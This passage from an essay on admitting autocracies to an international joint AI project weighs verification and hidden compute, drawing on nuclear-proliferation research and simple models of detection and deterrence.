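People who favor admitting autocracies would start with the access that other members get in return. Inspectors would be in the country and would know its data centers. Foreign scientists would work with its scientists every day and might notice if several of the best ones disappeared. The government would also have something to lose, because in Forethought's plan members earn a return on their investment, while a country that keeps training frontier models outside the project is cut off from trade in AI.

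These benefits might well fail to expose the project of the member with half a percent. The hidden chips would fall well within the 1.5 percent that Plan A's forecasters think a count could miss. Colleagues would help only if the member had taken people off the joint project, and a careful government would use people its partners had never met. Its delegates might know nothing about the secret project, like the Soviet diplomats who defended Biopreparat, so its partners would learn little from befriending them.

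Working together can involve a lot of contact but almost no verification, as it did in the smallpox campaign. Partners would learn much more from a government's membership if it came with the right to inspect sites unrelated to the joint project, but a government with something to hide would resist such inspections.

Partners who discovered the secret project would have to agree on how to respond. According to a critical essay on the AI Futures Project's plan, the plan is only half a deal because it explains in detail how each country would see what the other was doing but has no procedure for making decisions. Forethought's voting rules would settle some disputes, but a member that lost a vote might leave and take what it had learned with it.

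Membership in a joint project can make a secret one smaller. If China put most of its chips in declared data centers monitored by foreigners, it could not also use those chips in secret. If it stayed outside the joint project, it could use all its chips for its own.

Epoch AI's median estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or roughly 9 percent of the world's compute. If a joint project somehow had all the rest, an excluded China would have about a tenth as much compute as the project, and twenty times as much as the cheating member in the example. China would have to find more of its own methods. But even if its methods improved at half the usual rate on a logarithmic scale, it could match the joint project's starting point after ln(10) / (0.5 × ln(3)) years, or a little over four, compared with nearly five for the cheating member with full access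 to the research. On these assumptions, keeping China out would protect the research without slowing China down, and China could keep adding chips openly.

The comparison is crude, since a joint project would never own all the chips outside China, and China's are spread among many companies. The project's partners could also try to keep chips from China if it were excluded, as Washington does now, although smuggling has weakened those controls. But the result doesn't depend on exact numbers. A country that can already build a serious AI program has more to gain from keeping its computers than from reading its rivals' research.

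Outsiders could still see some of what an excluded China was doing. Its large data centers show up in satellite pictures, and much of what foreigners know about DeepSeek's methods comes from papers the company chose to publish. But DeepSeek could stop publishing, and probably would if China were shut out of a project that its rivals were using to get ahead. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own satellite organization, Intersputnik, in 1971. That did little harm, because two telephone networks can coexist. Forethought itself worries, however, that a project without China could lead to a race or a conflict.

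Washington may still refuse to let China in on these terms. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A would attract Beijing by giving it algorithms and time to catch up, the two concessions American politicians are least likely to accept. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment. This obstacle is real, but an American government that rejected the deal over these concessions would be betting that it could stay ahead of a rival whose work it could not inspect.

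The case for letting in a small autocracy with few chips is weaker. Its partners would learn little by inspecting it, because it could not do much alone, and they could limit its hardware by controlling what it buys. Full access to the research would give it the one thing it could not easily get elsewhere, which it could then sell to a government with more computers. Its partners could reasonably let it use finished models and give it a share of the profits, as Forethought proposes for cooperative outsiders, without showing it how the models are made.

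## Does regime type or technology decide who gets caught?

Biopreparat, Dimona and Iraq's nuclear program are famous because somebody exposed them, so we cannot use them to estimate how many governments cheat or how many get away with it. Political scientists have tried to estimate both from data on many countries.

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons found that human rights treaties improved governments' behavior most in countries that were partly democratic or becoming democratic. People in stable democracies already had most of the rights, and people in stable autocracies could not safely sue the government or organize against it. The treaties seem to have worked largely through citizens, which fits the idea that closed societies are harder to hold to their promises. But the finding applies only loosely to weapons treaties, because people know when the police have tortured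 them, while very few would ever learn of a secret laboratory.

In a 2000 study, Simmons found that governments that had promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict foreign payments mostly kept their word. Jana von Stein objected in 2005 that the IMF had encouraged governments to make the promise once they were ready to keep it. Researchers call this a selection effect. If a treaty mainly attracts governments that would have behaved well anyway, their good behavior does not show that the treaty changed anything.

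The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same problem, because a government that doesn't want nuclear weapons gives up little by signing. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that statistical studies of the treaty's effect have reached different results and asks whether statistics can settle the question.

### Which dictators want the bomb

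For years, studies found that democracies and autocracies were about equally likely to pursue nuclear weapons. In *Making It Personal*, Way and Weeks (2014) argue that researchers missed a difference by treating all autocracies alike. They single out personalist dictatorships, in which one leader dominates the army, the ruling party and the security services.

The draft version, Way and Weeks (2012), covers 1946 to 2009 and measures personalism with eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controls the security forces. Based on one list of nuclear programs, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4 percent of their years in power, compared with 2.7 percent for all other governments. Based on another list, the figures were 7 and 2.1 percent. After adjustment for differences such as military resources, wealth and number of neighbors, the odds of pursuing nuclear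 weapons were about five or six times as high for personalist regimes as for other governments.

Some of that gap could come from incompetence. Libya pursued the bomb from 1970 to 2003 without getting it, and each of those years counts toward the gap. Way and Weeks therefore ran a second analysis that counted only the start of each program. In their basic model, a personalist regime was about two and a half times as likely as another government to start a program in a given year. But they had only 15 to 17 starts to analyze, and in some versions the result was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

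Way and Weeks think personalist dictators have more to gain from nuclear weapons. A dictator who fears a coup does not want capable generals, and a nuclear program puts military power in the hands of scientists instead. Such a leader also has few colleagues who can object to the cost. They cite an estimate that North Korea was spending $700 million a year on nuclear weapons, close to 2 percent of its economy.

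These findings do not show that closed societies in general are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Stalin and Mao count as personalist in the data, but Khrushchev and Jiang Zemin do not, although they also ran closed societies. The data end three years before Xi Jinping became China's leader. Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016) notes that many dictatorships are becoming personalist, so a country's classification can change while an agreement is in force.

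The data also include only the programs that researchers know about. Way and Weeks used a list that had been revised, after new information came out, to count Egypt as pursuing nuclear weapons from 1965 to 1974. Suppose, with invented numbers, that open states start 10 secret programs and outsiders discover 90 percent of them, while closed states start 20 and outsiders discover 45 percent. Researchers would count nine programs in each group and conclude that regime type made no difference to how many were started.

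### Cheating inside a treaty or staying out

*Disaggregating Noncompliance* (Fuhrmann and Berejikian, 2012) comes closest to the worry about a joint AI project. It examined all countries with active nuclear weapons programs between 1968 and 2004. A government that wanted the bomb could join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and cheat, as Iraq did, or decline to sign it, as Israel did. The paper calls the first choice predation and the second abstention.

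Governments whose leaders faced stronger constraints on their power were less likely to join and cheat. Elections made no apparent difference. If the same holds for AI, the other members of a joint project should care more about whether a court or parliament can stop a country's leader than about whether the country holds elections.

The reason for this pattern is less clear. Fuhrmann and Berejikian argue that domestic constraints stop democratic leaders from making promises they do not mean to keep. But a parliament that can constrain a leader can also expose cheating, so democratic leaders may have stayed out because they expected to be caught. Either explanation would favor admitting constrained governments to a joint project. The sample, however, contains only governments that had already decided to pursue nuclear weapons, so it can show how an autocracy that wants a forbidden weapon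 is likely to behave, but not how many autocracies want one.

Governments also respond to one another's behavior. Kaplow (2014) argues that when states keep an agreement because others do, the agreement's compliance record affects whether they comply later, and finds strong support for this in data on nuclear nonproliferation violations. A secret program could therefore give other members a reason to start their own. That risk also gives a government that discovers a violation a reason to keep quiet, and violations that governments keep quiet about are missing from the researchers' data.

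### Secret science under bad management

Hymans argues in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that dictators may want nuclear weapons more than other leaders do, but that many are bad at getting them. He counts 17 serious attempts to build a bomb since the start of the nuclear age. The seven that began before 1970 all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2013, and those took about 17 years on average, although much of the science was no longer secret.

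Hymans blames management. The early successes came from states where scientists and engineers largely controlled their own work, while most later attempts came from states where a "big man" could overrule experts and reward flatterers. Iraq spent about a billion dollars and nearly a decade producing small amounts of enriched uranium. When American bombing began in 1991, the government made its top nuclear workers stay inside their facilities as human shields.

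A closed society does not have to run its laboratories this way. Hymans counts the Soviet bomb project among the well-managed ones, despite Stalin's rule. China tested its first bomb nine years after starting work, three years ahead of schedule, because General Nie Rongzhen put expertise above political loyalty. Hymans adds that the project was lucky to finish before the Cultural Revolution. China's nuclear submarine program was still under way then, and some of its best engineers ended up working on pig farms.

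The seventeen projects are a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides management. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and the United States pressed South Korea to give up its program in the 1970s, so outside pressure explains some of the later failures. *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) collects reviews of Hymans's book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*. All the reviewers admired the book, but Matthew Fuhrmann wanted closer attention to other explanations, and Gaurav Kampani doubted that the evidence showed meddling leaders to be the cause. Hymans argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't explain the slowdown, because its inspections were weak until the early 1990s, when the slowdown was already well under way.

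If Hymans is right, bad management helps outsiders because the project may fail and because a slow project has to stay hidden for longer. But this offers little comfort about China, since DeepSeek's models and the lithography machine in Shenzhen suggest that Chinese organizations can manage very difficult technical work, some of it in secret.

### What outsiders can see

Even a very closed state can fail to hide a violation. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* describes how international inspectors exposed North Korea's violations and made a diplomatic response possible, though they could not stop the country from leaving the treaty and building weapons. In 1992, inspectors' samples did not match what North Korea had said about its plutonium, and this physical evidence meant that no North Korean had to come forward.

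Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* that technology affects whether states can agree to limit a weapon, independently of politics. They rate each technology on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. A battleship's heavy guns and armor make it easy to tell from a freighter, while a military drone may look just like a commercial one. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology is riskier for the host because an inspector checking one weapon will also see other things that depend on the same technology.

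Arms control is hardest when a technology is widely used and its military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones. Inspection close enough to catch a violation then gives away too much. Vaynman and Volpe call this the dead zone. They build on the trade-off between detection and exposure that Coe and Vaynman described, and explain why it is worse for some weapons than for others.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) uses the same two scales and puts the computing clusters that train advanced AI between missiles and biology.

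| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely do people use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles before 1970 | Hardly | For a few tasks |
| Long-range missiles since 1970 | Easily | For a few tasks |
| Nuclear technology | Hardly | For a few tasks |
| Biology since 1953 | Hardly | Few military uses, many civilian ones |
| AI computing clusters | They can see the building but not its purpose | For a great many tasks |

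Missiles are the best evidence that technology matters apart from regime type. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. American satellites could already find Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet space program used the same rockets and launch pads as the military. Washington therefore wanted inspectors at both kinds of site, Moscow refused, and the talks failed. Over the next few years the Soviet Union moved its missiles into underground silos, while its space rockets grew larger and kept using well-known launch centers. By 1971 the Soviet Union was still a closed society, but American analysts could easily tell its missiles from its space rockets, and Washington stopped asking for inspections in the talks that led to the first missile limits.

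Limits on anti-satellite weapons became harder to verify as space technology changed. Until about 1970, satellites had a few specialized uses, and American intelligence was good at telling what each Soviet one was for. Later, spacecraft that could dock with satellites to repair them could also wreck them, and both armed forces and businesses came to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Although the United States was far more open than the Soviet Union, the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections might pose an unacceptable risk by revealing too much about American space systems.

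Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies, divided some by period to make 29 cases, and found that most fit the theory. Chemistry is an awkward case because it gets the same ratings as biology, yet they put only biology in the dead zone. In both fields, military uses are few and hard to distinguish from civilian uses, which are widespread. But the Chemical Weapons Convention has intrusive inspections, with limits that protect companies' trade secrets. Biology may therefore lack inspectors partly for political reasons, as Daley also notes, and a technology that looks impossible to inspect may be inspectable.

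Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone and think efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". They reason that military and civilian AI will look alike from outside, and that a government will not let rivals study algorithms that it uses throughout its economy and armed forces. That argument is good for finished AI systems but weaker for training, which needs large data centers. Harack and colleagues are fairly hopeful about verifying computation in known data centers, though they expect detailed rules for AI in weapons to remain very hard to check. One of their schemes for data centers would combine special-purpose hardware with a jointly verified facility that can run checks without exposing either side's secrets.

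### When cheating pays

Vaynman and Volpe explain why states can agree to limit some technologies and not others, but they do not test whether a closed state is more likely than an open one to get away with a violation. A simple model with invented numbers can show how regime type and technology combine.

Suppose a government gains *G* if it cheats and nobody finds out, and loses *C* if somebody does. If the probability of detection is *p*, the expected value of cheating is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pC*, which is positive when *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *C*). If *G* is 10 and *C* is 20, the threshold is 10/30, or one third.

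Now suppose reporters, employees and other citizens would expose a violation with probability 0.6 in an open state and 0.2 in a closed one. The expected value of cheating is then −8 for the open state and +4 for the closed one, so only the closed state gains by cheating.

Now suppose an independent check, such as chip tracking, catches 30 percent of violations in either state. The open state escapes detection only if both its citizens and the check miss the violation. The probability of that is 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.28, so its detection probability rises to 0.72. The closed state's rises to 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.44. The closed state is still much better at hiding violations, but both detection probabilities are now above one third, so neither government gains by cheating. A check that caught only 17 percent of violations would have been just enough. An agreement can therefore deter both sides without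 making them equally transparent.

How well outsiders can detect cheating depends on the technology. Suppose satellites have a 90 percent chance of finding a banned missile silo but only a 5 percent chance of finding a banned germ laboratory. With the same citizens as before, the total chance of detecting the silo is 96 percent in the open state and 92 percent in the closed one. For the laboratory, it is 62 percent and 24 percent. Regime type hardly matters for the silo, but for the laboratory it determines whether cheating is worth the risk. By this reasoning, regime type should matter little for a giant AI data center and a great deal for a small research team with a few chips.

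The result also depends on the stakes. If the punishment is weak, as it was at first after Pasechnik exposed Biopreparat, *C* might be only 5. The threshold then rises to two thirds, and the closed state gains by cheating even with the extra check. If a government believes that secret AI could give it a decisive advantage, *G* might be 100. Even if *C* is 20 again, the threshold is then 83 percent, and the extra check would deter neither state.

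Regime type can affect the punishment as well as the chance of detection. Way and Weeks suggest that foreign condemnation may even help a personalist dictator, who can blame the country's problems on foreigners and take credit for standing up to them. Such a leader has a lower *C*, so the other members would need a higher chance of detection to deter the same violation.

The check may also be less independent than assumed. If inspectors rely on tips from the same frightened citizens, they will catch less than 30 percent of violations in the closed state, and the total detection rate there will be below 44 percent.

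### How long a secret has to last

The model treats detection as a single event, but a secret program risks exposure every year. Suppose that risk is 5 percent a year, another invented figure. The chance of exposure is then under 10 percent over two years, but about 60 percent (1 − 0.95^18) over 18 years, roughly the time between the Soviet decision to expand the germ weapons program and Pasechnik's defection.

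With the earlier threshold of a one-third chance of exposure, cheating is worthwhile if the program can finish in less than about eight years. A well-run project that takes seven years, the shorter of Hymans's averages, has about a 30 percent chance of exposure and so falls below the threshold. At his longer average of 17 years, the chance rises to 58 percent. A closed society that manages its scientists well would therefore be harder to deter than one that manages them badly, even if their citizens are equally afraid to talk.

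The yearly risk of exposure is probably not constant. It probably rises when a government puts up buildings or hires many people, and falls once work becomes routine. A shorter project may also have to move faster and take more risks. But AI projects would still be hard to expose in time, since a government could train a model in months and use it right away. To have a 60 percent chance of exposing a project within two years, outsiders would need about a 37 percent chance each year, more than seven times the rate in the example.

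Timing also matters because, although a government that gets caught in the model loses its gain, a real government that has already trained an AI system can keep and copy it. Daley therefore wants monitoring throughout each training run and a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity.
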